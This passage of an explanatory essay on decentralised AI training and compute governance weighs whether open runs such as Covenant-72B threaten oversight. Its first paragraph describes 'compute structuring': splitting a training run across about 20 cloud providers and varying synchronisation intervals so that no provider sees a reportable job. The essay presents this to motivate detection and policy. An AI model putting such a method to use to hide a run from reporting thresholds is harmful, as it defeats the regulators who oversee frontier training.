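Developers can also evade thresholds deliberately by splitting one run among several cloud providers so that no provider sees a job large enough to report, which Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. If 20 providers each host an equal share of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, each handles 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Methods such as DiLoCo make this easier because the parts need to exchange results only every half hour or so, and a developer could vary the interval to disguise the pattern. Providers could check for this by comparing which addresses their customers send large amounts of data to,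 but Kryś and colleagues think work on such checks is moving too slowly.

When a company links its own large sites, they remain easy to spot because of their size and because the fibre between them requires visible construction. An open run is much less visible. Covenant-72B's 20 servers would together draw about 0.3 megawatts, compared with hundreds of megawatts for a large AI site.

The most serious loss for oversight would be having no one to hold responsible. Kryś and colleagues worry about networks in which machines recruit, check and pay one another, with no coordinator whom a government could order to stop. Even models that anyone can download currently need a cluster with an owner to run on a large scale, and that safeguard would disappear if such a network also ran the finished model. No training system had become that decentralised when they wrote in July 2025, and every run since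 then has had a company or a named founder behind it. If Dare's account is right, one person could cut off a project's payments on Bittensor, which weakens Bittensor's claims to be decentralised but means that a court could identify someone to hold responsible.

Decentralised training weakens export controls on chips less than other forms of oversight, because spreading a run out does not reduce the computation it needs and usually increases it. Limits on the fast networking equipment that links whole clusters become somewhat less effective, because nodes can do without it if they exchange updates infrequently. Kryś and colleagues suggest aiming controls at memory speed and at the links inside a server, which every node still needs.

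### Early warning or little urgency?

The main argument for little urgency is that few organisations can afford frontier training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who think fears about decentralised training are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even if the training is spread across many locations. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses.

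That argument is convincing for companies that split their own runs. For volunteers, the article relies on Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, who thought the internet too slow and unreliable for frontier training on ordinary computers. His colleagues later disagreed with him about the technology but reached much the same conclusion for now, because open networks lack the chips. The results of 2026 fit their analysis better, because strangers trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet but nobody then assembled the machines for anything larger.

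Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could make decentralised training more feasible, since it needs fewer exchanges between chips. But INTELLECT-2 relied on one trusted cluster for the training itself, so a much larger run of that kind would still need a large site.

Kryś and colleagues argue for early warning because powerful models could spread through a channel that governments have no way to watch. They do not claim that open runs will overtake the large companies, which they expect to adopt any method that proves useful. Some of the start-ups' own targets now look too optimistic. They aimed to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, and Prime Intellect trained its next model in a single cluster. Epoch AI also thinks that regulation could struggle to keep up if open runs did reach the frontier. It adds that rules enforced through large data centres cannot cover models small enough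 to train on a decentralised network, and that this size limit will keep rising even if the gap to the frontier does not shrink.

How much decentralised training matters today depends largely on which models people can already download. Someone who wants a capable model without supervision has no reason to organise 20 servers for 80 days when companies give away better ones. Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to matter most if companies stop publishing model weights. They accept that governments may not need to intervene if open runs stay far behind and defences improve. They also want a proper estimate of how much computing power consumer cards and small clusters could supply together.
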